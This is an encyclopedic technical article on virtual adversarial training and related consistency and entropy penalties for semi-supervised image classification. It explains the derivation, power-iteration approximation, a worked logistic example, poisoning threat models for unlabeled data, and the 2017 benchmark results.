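# Virtual adversarial training and related penalties: robust semi-supervised learning from adversarial unlabeled inputs

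## Learning from unlabeled inputs, and two ways they can be adversarial

Virtual adversarial training trains a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, when only a few of the training examples are labeled. Each training step searches for the small change to each input that would most alter the model's current prediction, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows with the resulting change in the prediction. The search needs no labels, so it also works on unlabeled inputs. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) presented the method mainly as a way to make classifiers more accurate. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) later used nearly the same penalty to make classifiers resist deliberate attack.

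### Semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set together with a large unlabeled one. It exists because unlabeled data is easier to collect than labelled data. Anyone can scrape a million photographs from the web, but somebody has to look at each one to label it.

*A survey on semi-supervised learning* (van Engelen and Hoos, 2019) uses points in a plane to show how unlabeled inputs can help. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of 100 points, and only one point per class is labeled. A learner with only the two labeled points will most likely put its boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. If one of those points is at the edge of its cloud, the boundary cuts through a cloud. The other 198 points show where the clouds are, so a learner that also uses them can put a better boundary in the sparse gap and needs the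 two labels only to tell which side is which class.

This works only if classes and clouds line up, and that is an assumption about the world. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, give the standard statements:

- **Smoothness assumption:** if two points in a densely populated region are close, their outputs should be close too.
- **Cluster assumption:** points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class.

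The cluster assumption is equivalent to low-density separation, the assumption that the decision boundary lies in a region with few points. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. For example, when classifying handwritten 0s and 1s, a digit exactly on the boundary would be something like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

Smoothness can also spread a label to distant points through a chain of nearby ones. Suppose a labeled point is close to an unlabeled point, which is close to a second unlabeled point that is far from the labeled one. The label carries over to the first unlabeled point and from there to the second. In this way, a single label can cover a whole cluster, whatever its shape.

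Sources disagree about what a gap between clusters implies for the outputs. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) states that points on either side of a low-density region must have distant outputs, while Chapelle and colleagues hold only that the outputs need not be close. The weaker claim is safer because a class may consist of several clusters, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

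The assumptions fail in a simple example from *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. Grandvalet and Bengio kept two Gaussian clusters but made the label depend on which of two coordinates was larger, so the correct boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, not through the gap between them. Unlabeled data can improve predictions only if the distribution of inputs, p(x), carries information about the distribution of labels given the input, p(y|x). Otherwise, unlabeled data may make predictions worse.

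Photographs pose a further difficulty because distance between pixel values is a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing. Van Engelen and Hoos observe that most semi-supervised methods for images therefore rely on a weak form of smoothness, which requires only that the prediction stay the same when an input changes slightly.

### The objective and its penalties

Write θ for the model's parameters and p_θ(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to class y on input x. With n labelled pairs (x_i, y_i) and m unlabeled inputs u_j, the methods here all minimise something of the form

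$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Omega(\theta; u_j).
$$

The first term is the labeled loss, usually −log p_θ(y_i|x_i), which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The second term is a penalty Ω on unlabeled inputs, weighted by λ. With λ = 0, the learner ignores the unlabeled set. The penalty can also include the labeled inputs, since it doesn't use their labels.

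Unlabeled inputs need a separate penalty because they don't affect the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under the model. Grandvalet and Bengio explain that an unlabeled input is compatible with every class, so it contributes the logarithm of the sum of all the class probabilities to the log-likelihood. That sum is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 whatever the parameters are. Since unlabeled inputs don't change the labelled loss, however many there are, a classifier of this kind can learn from them only through the penalty Ω, which introduces the assumption about clusters.

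Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, sort the penalties they study into two families. One is consistency regularisation, which adds a consistency penalty: a term that grows when the model's prediction on an input differs from its prediction on a changed version of that input. To measure the difference, many methods use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two distributions p and q over the same classes,

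$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \;=\; \sum_{y} p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.
$$

It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Say the model gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on a photograph, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a slightly altered copy. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.31, so the order matters. A consistency penalty with a change r to the input u can then take the form

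$$
\Omega(\theta;u) \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|u+r)\big).
$$

The change r is a vector that has to be small, and a norm measures its length. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The perturbation radius ε is the maximum length allowed for r in the chosen norm.

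The radius of a perturbation means little unless the norm is also given. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An image has 3,072 such values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than fifty times its L∞ norm.

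A consistency penalty favours a boundary that runs through a region with few unlabeled inputs, provided that the changes r are large enough to carry nearby inputs across the boundary. The labelled loss requires predictions to change somewhere between the labelled cats and the labelled dogs. Each unlabeled input within reach of the boundary adds to the penalty, so the total is smaller if predictions change in a sparse region than in a crowded one.

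The other family is entropy minimisation, which comes from Grandvalet and Bengio. Here the penalty is the entropy of the prediction,

$$
H(u) \;=\; -\sum_{y} p_\theta(y|u)\,\log p_\theta(y|u),
$$

which is about 0.69 for an even split between two classes, about 0.33 for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, and zero for complete certainty. It pushes the model towards confident predictions on unlabeled inputs. Pseudo-labels have a similar effect. A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to an unlabeled input, typically its most probable class, and that training then treats as if a person had supplied it. Some methods accept a pseudo-label only when its probability passes a threshold.

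Consistency penalties and entropy minimisation each discourage a failure that the other misses. A model that answers 50–50 on every input has a consistency penalty of zero, but entropy minimisation rules that answer out. Entropy depends only on the prediction at the input itself, so a model could be certain at each of its training inputs and still change its answer abruptly just beside them. Grandvalet and Bengio saw this problem and added a smoothness constraint. Miyato and colleagues added an entropy term to their consistency penalty in some of their experiments.

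### Adversarial examples, and why adversarial training needs a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise the original class. Random noise of the same size often does no harm, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. An attacker can find a harmful direction by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

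The usual defence is to train on such examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this adversarial training into one formula:

$$
\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].
$$

The inner maximisation finds the change δ within the radius that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss under that change. For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever a step takes it outside.

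The label y appears inside the maximum, and without it neither the search for a perturbation nor the parameter update is defined. For example, a model might give a photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "frog". If the label is "cat", the search is for a change that lowers the probability of "cat", but if the label is "dog", the change must lower the probability of "dog", which may well push the image further towards "cat". The same image and model thus yield different, perhaps opposite, perturbations depending on the label. The parameter update also needs the label, because it must raise the probability of the correct class on the altered image.

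Virtual adversarial training avoids the need for a true label by using the model's current prediction in its place, which is the "virtual" label that gives the method its name. Miyato and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model's prediction should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. This justification is awkward because the method is mainly used when there are few.

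With this substitution, the formula penalises changes in the model's prediction near an input, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalises error there. If the model classifies an image of a dog and every nearby image as a cat, the consistency penalty is zero even though the answer is wrong, so the model has to learn the correct answer from the labelled term.

### Who chooses the unlabeled inputs

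The phrase "adversarial unlabeled example" can now mean either a harmless unlabeled input that the learner perturbs during training or an input that an outsider has planted in the unlabeled set. Unlabeled data that are merely irrelevant fall between the two. The table also lists the attack on a finished model, because much of the work on perturbing inputs during training is meant to resist it.

| Situation | What the adversary controls | Goal | How to measure the outcome |
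| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation during training | A change to each unlabeled input, within the radius | The largest change in the current prediction | Clean or robust accuracy of the finished model |
| Test-time attack | A change to an input of the finished model, within the radius | A wrong prediction | Robust accuracy |
| Irrelevant unlabeled data | Nothing; there is no adversary | None | Clean accuracy, against the same model trained on the labelled set alone |
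| Unlabeled-data poisoning | A small share of the unlabeled set | Often a chosen wrong label for one chosen input | Whether the finished model gives that label |

In the first row, the "adversary" is a subroutine in the learner's code. It starts from an ordinary photograph, computes a perturbation against the current parameters, and discards it after the update, so the unlabeled set doesn't change. The measure of success depends on the goal. Miyato and colleagues mostly looked at clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Uesato and colleagues wanted robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

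A test-time attack does involve an outsider. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, calls it "evasion" and places it after training, when the attacker can alter inputs but can no longer influence what the model learned. The attacker may know the model's parameters or may only be able to send it queries. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no change within the radius causes an error. Researchers cannot check every change, so they run a particular attack, such as PGD, and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might find errors that this one missed, so the figure is an upper estimate unless a proof accompanies it.

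Perturbing inputs during training in effect simulates this attack, and does so fairly closely if the norm and radius match those of the attack. They may not match, since training methods use different norms. Miyato and colleagues bound the change in the L2 norm, while Uesato and colleagues bound it in the L∞ norm.

Unlabeled data can be irrelevant without anyone having altered it or intending harm. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a model that must tell ten people's faces apart. Its builders have only a few pictures of each person, so they add a large unlabeled collection of random faces, almost none of which will show any of the ten. A picture of anyone else is an out-of-class input, meaning that it belongs to none of the classes the model is being trained to recognise. The objective has no term for relevance, so the penalties apply to pictures of strangers too, and entropy minimisation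 pushes the model to be confident about which of the ten people a stranger is. The natural way to test for harm is to compare the model with the same model trained only on the labelled pictures, after tuning both equally carefully.

Poisoning brings the outsider back, at an earlier stage. In the threat model of Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, the victim scrapes unlabeled examples from the public internet, and anyone who can upload files can therefore contribute to the training set. The attacker picks a target input x* and a wrong label y*, and may insert a set of inputs U_p that amounts to less than 1% of the unlabeled set U. The attacker also knows the type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labelled examples. If T stands for the training procedure, X for the labelled set and f_θ(x) for the class that the trained model predicts,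 the attack succeeds when

$$
\theta = T(X,\; U \cup U_p) \quad\text{gives}\quad f_{\theta}(x^*) = y^*.
$$

The attacker supplies no labels and does not modify x* at test time. Measuring clean accuracy does little to detect the attack, because the attack needs to change only one prediction. Human review would help, but Carlini points out that it defeats the purpose of collecting unlabeled data, which is to avoid having people look at each example.

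NIST distinguishes the targeted poisoning described above from availability attacks, which degrade the model's overall performance and so do show up in ordinary accuracy figures. It also lists backdoor attacks, which make the model misclassify any input that carries a particular pattern. The attacker must place this pattern in both the training data and the test input.

The two meanings of "adversarial" differ in whether the adversary chooses the perturbation r or the input u. When the learner perturbs its own data, u is an ordinary data point, and the learner searches for r within a radius it has set. A poisoner chooses u without any such limit, so the planted input need not resemble a real photograph. A consistency penalty has the same form in both cases, so training also smooths the model's predictions around the attacker's points.

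## How virtual adversarial training computes its penalty

Virtual adversarial training must search for the worst perturbation of every input in a batch at every training step, and a thorough search would take far more computation than the training itself. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced a shortcut that reduces the search to one backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a network's gradients. Their 2017 paper kept the shortcut and clarified the objective.

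### From a missing label to a loss

Miyato and colleagues measure how far a perturbation moves the model's output from its current prediction, which they use in place of the true label for both labeled and unlabeled inputs.

The formulas need two symbols for the parameters. Let θ̂ be their values at the current training step, which are just numbers, and let θ be the variable that the update is about to change. The virtual adversarial perturbation is

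$$
r_{\mathrm{vadv}}(x) \;=\; \arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x+r)\big),
$$

and the virtual adversarial loss is the divergence that this perturbation causes:

$$
\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta) \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot|x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}})\big).
$$

LDS stands for "local distributional smoothness". The 2015 paper defined it with a minus sign and maximised it, so a higher LDS meant a smoother model. The 2017 paper kept the name but dropped the minus sign, so its LDS increases as the model gets less smooth, despite the name. Anyone comparing the two has to flip the sign of one.

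Averaging over all n labelled and m unlabeled inputs gives the training objective,

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i|x_i) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{x}\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta),
$$

where α is the weight of the penalty. (The letter λ stands for an eigenvalue from here on.)

Virtual adversarial training uses the whole predicted distribution in place of a label, not just the most probable class. If the model gives a photograph 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "frog", a change to the photograph that moves probability from "dog" to "frog" adds to the loss even though "cat" remains the most probable class.

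### Why the gradient gives no direction

With a true label, the search has an easy start. The loss −log p(y|x + r) usually slopes at r = 0, so a single gradient g gives the approximation r ≈ εg/‖g‖₂. The same recipe fails for the virtual adversarial loss. The KL divergence is zero at r = 0, because the two predictions are then the same, and it is never negative. So r = 0 is a minimum, and the gradient there is zero. A direct calculation shows where the slope goes:

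$$
\nabla_r D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big|_{r=0} = -\sum_y p(y|x)\,\nabla_x\log p(y|x) = -\sum_y \nabla_x p(y|x) = -\nabla_x 1 = 0.
$$

The class probabilities sum to one, so raising some must lower the others, and these changes cancel exactly when weighted by the model's own probabilities.

The next term in the expansion is the curvature. For small r,

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H r,\qquad H=\sum_y p(y|x)\,g_y g_y^{\top},\qquad g_y=\nabla_x\log p(y|x).
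$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r, taken at r = 0. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) explains that H equals the Fisher information matrix of the input. Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of how sharply a distribution responds to a parameter, which here is the input. The product rᵀHr is the sum over classes of p(y|x)(g_y·r)², where g_y·r is how fast the log-probability of class y changes along r.

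The derivation needs a divergence that is smooth at zero. Terjék (2019) notes that the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) is not smooth there, in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, which uses the same search to train image generators.

Finding the worst small perturbation now means maximising rᵀHr over vectors of length at most ε. An eigenvector of H is a direction u that H stretches without turning, so that Hu = λu, and the stretch factor λ is its eigenvalue. Because H is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular unit eigenvectors u₁, u₂, and so on, which can be ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Write r as a sum of pieces cᵢuᵢ. Then

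$$
r^{\top}Hr=\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i c_i^2\le\varepsilon^2 .
$$

The length limit caps the sum of the squares cᵢ² at ε², and the loss is largest when the whole sum is in c₁², the term for the largest eigenvalue λ₁. The worst perturbation is therefore about εu₁ or −εu₁, and the loss it causes is about ½ε²λ₁.

### Power iteration without the matrix

A 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, so H has more than nine million entries. The time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of values, and the learner would have to compute them again for each input at each step.

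Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector of H by starting from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replacing it with Hd, rescaled to length one. Each multiplication by H scales the component of d along uᵢ by λᵢ, so the component along u₂ shrinks relative to the one along u₁ by the factor λ₂/λ₁. Unless the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to u₁, d turns towards u₁ or −u₁.

The procedure only ever uses the product Hd, which is the rate at which the gradient of the divergence changes as r moves along d. Two gradients a small distance ξ apart give an estimate of it:

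$$
Hd \;\approx\; \frac{\nabla_r D\big|_{r=\xi d}-\nabla_r D\big|_{r=0}}{\xi} \;=\; \frac{\nabla_r D\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}.
$$

The second gradient in the difference is the vanishing gradient that made the first-order approach fail. Because it is known to be zero, the method needs one less backpropagation. Dividing by ξ is also unnecessary because the next operation rescales the vector. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth in all their 2017 experiments, and Terjék saw no significant effect from changing it in his. Hd can be computed exactly, but the 2015 paper did not use the exact method because it was awkward to implement in some of the deep-learning software of the time.

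One training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on x and store its prediction.
2. Draw a random vector d and rescale it to length 1.
3. Run the model on x + ξd, compute the divergence from the stored prediction, and backpropagate to the input to get a gradient g.
4. Replace d with g/‖g‖₂. Do steps 3 and 4 K times in all.
5. Set r = εd.
6. Run the model on x + r and compute the divergence from the stored prediction. Average it over the batch, multiply by α, add the labelled loss, and update θ while treating the stored prediction and r as constants.

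Step 5 of the pseudocode in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor ε, although the paper's formula includes it. The code in CleverHans, a software library of attacks on models, multiplies by ε.

Each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations: one for each of the K rounds, one for the gradient of the penalty with respect to θ, and one for the gradient of the labelled loss. With K = 1 that is three, compared with one for ordinary supervised training. The passes need not take equal computation, because they can use different numbers of inputs. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues used 64 inputs per step for the labelled loss and 256 for the penalty. Measured times can also be lower than the count suggests. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) reports that an epoch with the penalty on CIFAR-10 took 1.37 times as long as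 a supervised one.

### Why one round is usually enough

It is not obvious that K = 1 should work, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. *Taming Curvature* (2026) uses power iteration on a different Hessian, that of the training loss with respect to a model's parameters. It puts the expected overlap at the order of 1/√d in d dimensions, which is about 0.02 when d = 3,072. It also describes power iteration from a random start as computationally demanding because it takes several rounds to converge.

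Still, Miyato and colleagues found no benefit from using more than one round. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The penalty's value rose considerably between K = 0 rounds (random noise) and K = 1, then levelled off. They infer that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂ in their experiments, and warn that this may not hold for other datasets and models.

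The structure of H is part of the explanation. With C classes, H is a sum of only C terms, one for each g_y, and because Σ p(y|x)g_y = 0, at most C − 1 of its eigenvalues are nonzero. For ten classes that leaves nine directions out of 3,072, and the first multiplication by H removes everything outside them. Rescaling then restores the vector's length, so the result depends on how large its component along u₁ is relative to the other eight, and the tiny initial overlap with u₁ hardly matters.

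If the random start overlaps equally with all nine eigenvectors and λ₁ is ten times each of the other eigenvalues, one round of power iteration reaches about 93% of the largest possible value of rᵀHr. This falls to 67% if λ₁ is only twice each of the others.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to avoid iteration. It computes the leading eigenvector of H from a C-by-C matrix, which is trivial for ten classes. However, this method needs the gradient g_y for every class, whereas one round of power iteration needs a single gradient. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses the approximation, applying one finite-difference round to radio signals.

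### A two-class example

A logistic model with two input values is small enough to check by hand. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the logit z = w·x + b is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. In this example, the weight vector is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the radius is ε = 0.2. The decision boundary is the line z = 0.

The gradients of the two log-probabilities are (1 − p)w and −pw. Putting them into the formula for H gives

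$$
H = p(1-p)\,ww^{\top} = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12\\ 12 & 16\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Its eigenvalues are 25p(1 − p) along w and 0 perpendicular to w, where the logit doesn't change. The worst perturbation is therefore (0.12, 0.16) or its negative, and either one changes the logit by 1. The quadratic estimate of the loss is ½ · 0.2² · 25p(1 − p) = ½p(1 − p).

| Logit of the input | Radius | Quadratic estimate | Exact divergence, logit lowered | Exact divergence, logit raised |
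| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0088 | 0.0125 | 0.0066 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 5.80 | 0.16 |

On the boundary, the quadratic estimate is good, and a step in either direction causes the same divergence. At a logit of 4, where the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.982, a step towards the boundary causes nearly twice the divergence of a step away from it, and the quadratic estimate falls between the two.

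The quadratic form has the same value for both steps, since (−r)ᵀH(−r) = rᵀHr. As Zhao and colleagues note, an eigenvector gives a line but not which way to point along it. In this model, Hd equals p(1 − p)(w·d)w, so a single round of power iteration finds the line exactly, and the sign of w·d determines which way the perturbation points. A start at (1, 0) gives w·d = 3 and raises the logit, while a start at (−1, 0) lowers it. A random start is equally likely to do either, so the expected loss at a logit of 4 is about 0.0095, below the maximum of 0.0125.

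Kim and colleagues prove that in logistic regression the truly worst small perturbation always points towards the boundary. For p above one half, the exact divergences in the two directions differ by approximately

$$
\tfrac13\,p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\varepsilon^3\|w\|^3 ,
$$

or 0.0057 in the example, against an actual gap of 0.0059. The gap comes from the third-order term of the expansion, which the method discards. They propose a simple repair: compute the divergence for both signs and keep the larger. Zhao and colleagues, whose aim is to attack a finished model, also flip the sign when the first choice fails to raise the loss, but their check uses the true label.

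The last row of the table shows that the repair matters more at a larger radius. The gap between the two divergences at first grows with the cube of the radius. At a radius of 2, a step towards the boundary causes about 36 times the divergence of a step away from it, and the estimate of 0.88 is accurate for neither step.

### What ε and α control, and what random noise would do instead

Substituting ½ε²λ₁ for the loss turns the penalty into

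$$
\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_x \mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2\cdot\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_x\lambda_1(x,\theta).
$$

For small radii, α and ε thus act as a single setting, and doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε. This worked for them, but the radii they chose were not always small. They describe the perturbed CIFAR-10 images at the best radius as "on the verge of total corruption". At that size the quadratic approximation may not hold, and α controls only how strongly the model is pushed to be smooth, while ε also controls how far from each input it must be smooth.

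The penalty mainly affects inputs near the decision boundary, where the eigenvalue is larger. In the logistic example, λ₁ is 6.25 on the boundary and 0.44 at a logit of 4. The 2017 paper illustrates this with 8 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled points in a plane and a network with 50 hidden units. Early in training, the boundary ran across the clusters, and the loss was high at points near it. The boundary still lay over the inputs after ten updates, but further training moved it off them until the points in each cluster had the same prediction.

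Random noise is the obvious cheaper alternative, since it needs no search. Take a perturbation of length ε in a uniformly random direction among I input dimensions. Its average effect, in the quadratic approximation, is

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 r^{\top}Hr\big] \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2I}\sum_i\lambda_i .
$$

So noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training penalises only the largest. *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) derived this contrast for models with Gaussian outputs. In these models, the sum equals the squared size of the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs), which links noise to a much older penalty.

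The factor 1/I makes the effect of noise much smaller than that of the worst-case perturbation at the same radius. With ten classes, the sum is at most 9λ₁, so on a CIFAR-10 image, where I = 3,072, the average effect of noise is at most 9/3,072 of the worst case, or about 0.3%. A larger α can make up for the weaker penalty, but it doesn't change how the penalty weights different directions. A model with one very sensitive direction and eight mildly sensitive ones can reduce the sum by becoming less sensitive in any of the nine, but it can reduce the maximum only by becoming less sensitive in the worst one.

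That argument doesn't apply to two classes, because only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the sum therefore equals the maximum. In the logistic example, noise gives the same penalty at half the strength, 0.0625 on the boundary. Any advantage of the search in a two-class problem must come from the stronger penalty, steadier gradients, or radii too large for the quadratic approximation.

Virtual adversarial training does produce steadier gradients than random noise. Miyato and colleagues measured how much the gradient of the penalty varied between random draws, relative to its average. On MNIST, the variation under random noise was up to three times that under virtual adversarial training. To test whether this explained the difference in accuracy, they averaged nine random perturbations per update, which reduced the variation to a similar level early in training, and set α to 7 after tuning it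 for the noise method alone. The model trained with noise was still less accurate. This suggests that the maximization itself causes the difference, at least with ten classes and a radius of 2.0 for both methods.

### What the update treats as constant

The loss depends on the parameters through the clean prediction, the perturbation r, and the prediction at x + r, but training differentiates only through the last. The first distribution in the formula for LDS therefore uses θ̂, and step 6 of the procedure treats the clean prediction and r as constants.

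The reasons for treating r and the clean prediction as constants are mostly empirical. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues found that the derivative of r with respect to θ was so volatile that including it spoiled the regularisation, and that ignoring it gave better accuracy on new data. They did better still when they also fixed the clean prediction. This second choice, the stop-gradient, gives the training step a fixed target. Terjék also found the stop-gradient important when he repeated one of the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels, although his image-generation models trained best without it.

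The logistic example suggests why a movable target is a problem. Suppose the input has a logit of 4 and is perturbed towards the boundary, to a logit of 3, so the prediction falls from 0.982 to 0.953. With the target fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to the perturbed logit is 0.953 − 0.982 = −0.029, so the update raises that logit and moves the boundary away from the input. With the target free, the update can also close the gap by making the clean prediction, p, less confident. The derivative with respect to the clean logit is p(1 − p) · (4 − 3), or 0.018, which pushes the clean logit down. If both logits respond alike to a change in the parameters, this cancels about 60% of the upward push on the perturbed logit.

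A perturbation with the wrong sign does limited damage here. A step away from the boundary, to a logit of 5, gives a derivative of +0.011, so the update lowers the perturbed logit. But this derivative is less than half the size of the one for a step toward the boundary, so the updates still push the boundary away when averaged over random starts.

### Why the parametrisation does not matter

The virtual adversarial loss depends only on the function from inputs to predictions, so two sets of parameters that define the same function get the same penalty. Many familiar penalties instead act directly on the parameters, as weight decay does by adding the sum of their squares.

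Miyato and colleagues show the difference with linear regression, where the model predicts a normal distribution with mean θ·x and variance σ². The worst perturbation there causes a divergence of exactly

$$
\frac{\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2},
$$

which looks just like weight decay. Now store each weight as the cube of a new parameter, so that a weight of 8 becomes a parameter of 2. Weight decay on the new parameter charges 4 where it used to charge 64, although the model's predictions are unchanged. The virtual adversarial loss still charges in proportion to 64.

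The same problem arises in deep networks, even when nobody chooses odd coordinates. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values and block negative ones. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the weight decay penalty but leaves every prediction and the virtual adversarial loss the same.

Reparametrising the model changes neither the value of the objective nor the function that minimises it, but gradient descent may still take a different route and stop at a different solution. The objective does depend on the scale of the inputs, because ε measures a distance between them. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255, for example, requires multiplying ε by 255.

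### What a small penalty leaves open

A low virtual adversarial loss at the training inputs is evidence of robustness only within ε of those inputs. Even there, power iteration may miss the worst perturbation, so the computed loss can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. For this reason, methods that aim to resist attack usually run several steps of this search.

The search can also find a misleading direction, and no choice of sign fully fixes this. It uses the curvature at the input itself, so if a deep network's class probabilities fluctuate on a small scale, the curvature reflects those fluctuations. Kim and colleagues show a case in which the worst small perturbation points away from the boundary for this reason. They argue that training with the penalty partly corrects the problem by removing such fluctuations. Their evidence is a visual comparison of MNIST digits after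 long steps in the adversarial direction. For a model trained with the penalty, the steps produced what look like mixtures of two digits, while without it the results still resembled the original digit.

The radius is also measured in the L2 norm, for which the leading eigenvector gives the direction that maximises the quadratic estimate. Under an L∞ limit of 0.2, the perturbation (0.2, 0.2) is allowed, and it changes the logistic model's logit by 1.4 instead of 1. This raises the quadratic estimate on the boundary from 0.125 to 0.245. With more than two classes, the maximiser under an L∞ limit is generally not an eigenvector. Wei and colleagues take the sign of each entry of the leading eigenvector, which stays within the limit but may not be the worst perturbation.

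It is also easy to make a model smooth in ways that reduce its accuracy. According to the 2015 paper, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and random noise can all produce very smooth models with suitable settings, but they do so by flattening the predictions everywhere.

Finally, the target in the loss is the model's current prediction, not the true label. If the input at a logit of 4 really belongs to class 0, the perturbation, the divergence and the derivative of −0.029 are all the same as before. The update still moves the boundary away from this input, which makes the model more confident in the wrong class.

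## What virtual adversarial training adds to accuracy when labels are few

A penalty that uses the model's current prediction as its target can spread wrong predictions as easily as right ones, so only experiments can show whether it raises accuracy. The main early evidence comes from a 2017 paper by Miyato and colleagues, who hid most of the labels in three image datasets and trained on the remaining data.

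### The original experiments

Miyato and colleagues kept 100 or 1,000 labels on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. They chose the radius using 1,000 labelled validation images, which for CIFAR-10 came out of the 4,000. They ran each experiment three times with different labelled images. As a control, they trained some networks with the same penalty but a random perturbation instead of an adversarial one.

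The table gives test error in per cent, without image augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images).

| Dataset and labels | Network | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial | Virtual adversarial plus entropy minimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Small convolutional | 18.56 | 14.87 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | Large convolutional | – | 14.18 | 13.15 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | Small convolutional | 8.41 | 6.83 | – |
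| SVHN, 1,000 | Large convolutional | – | 5.77 | 4.28 |
| MNIST, 100 | Fully connected | 6.81 | 1.36 | – |
| MNIST, 1,000 | Fully connected | 1.58 | 1.27 | – |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, choosing the direction of the noise adversarially instead of at random cut errors by a fifth, or 3.7 points. Results varied between runs by 0.3 points or less, far less than this difference. On MNIST, the advantage was very large with 100 labels and small with 1,000.

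These were strong results for 2017. The lowest earlier CIFAR-10 error in the paper's comparison was 16.55%, from the Π-model, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on two randomly altered passes of the same input. On MNIST with 100 labels, however, some methods that also model how the images are generated did better, with errors as low as 0.93%.

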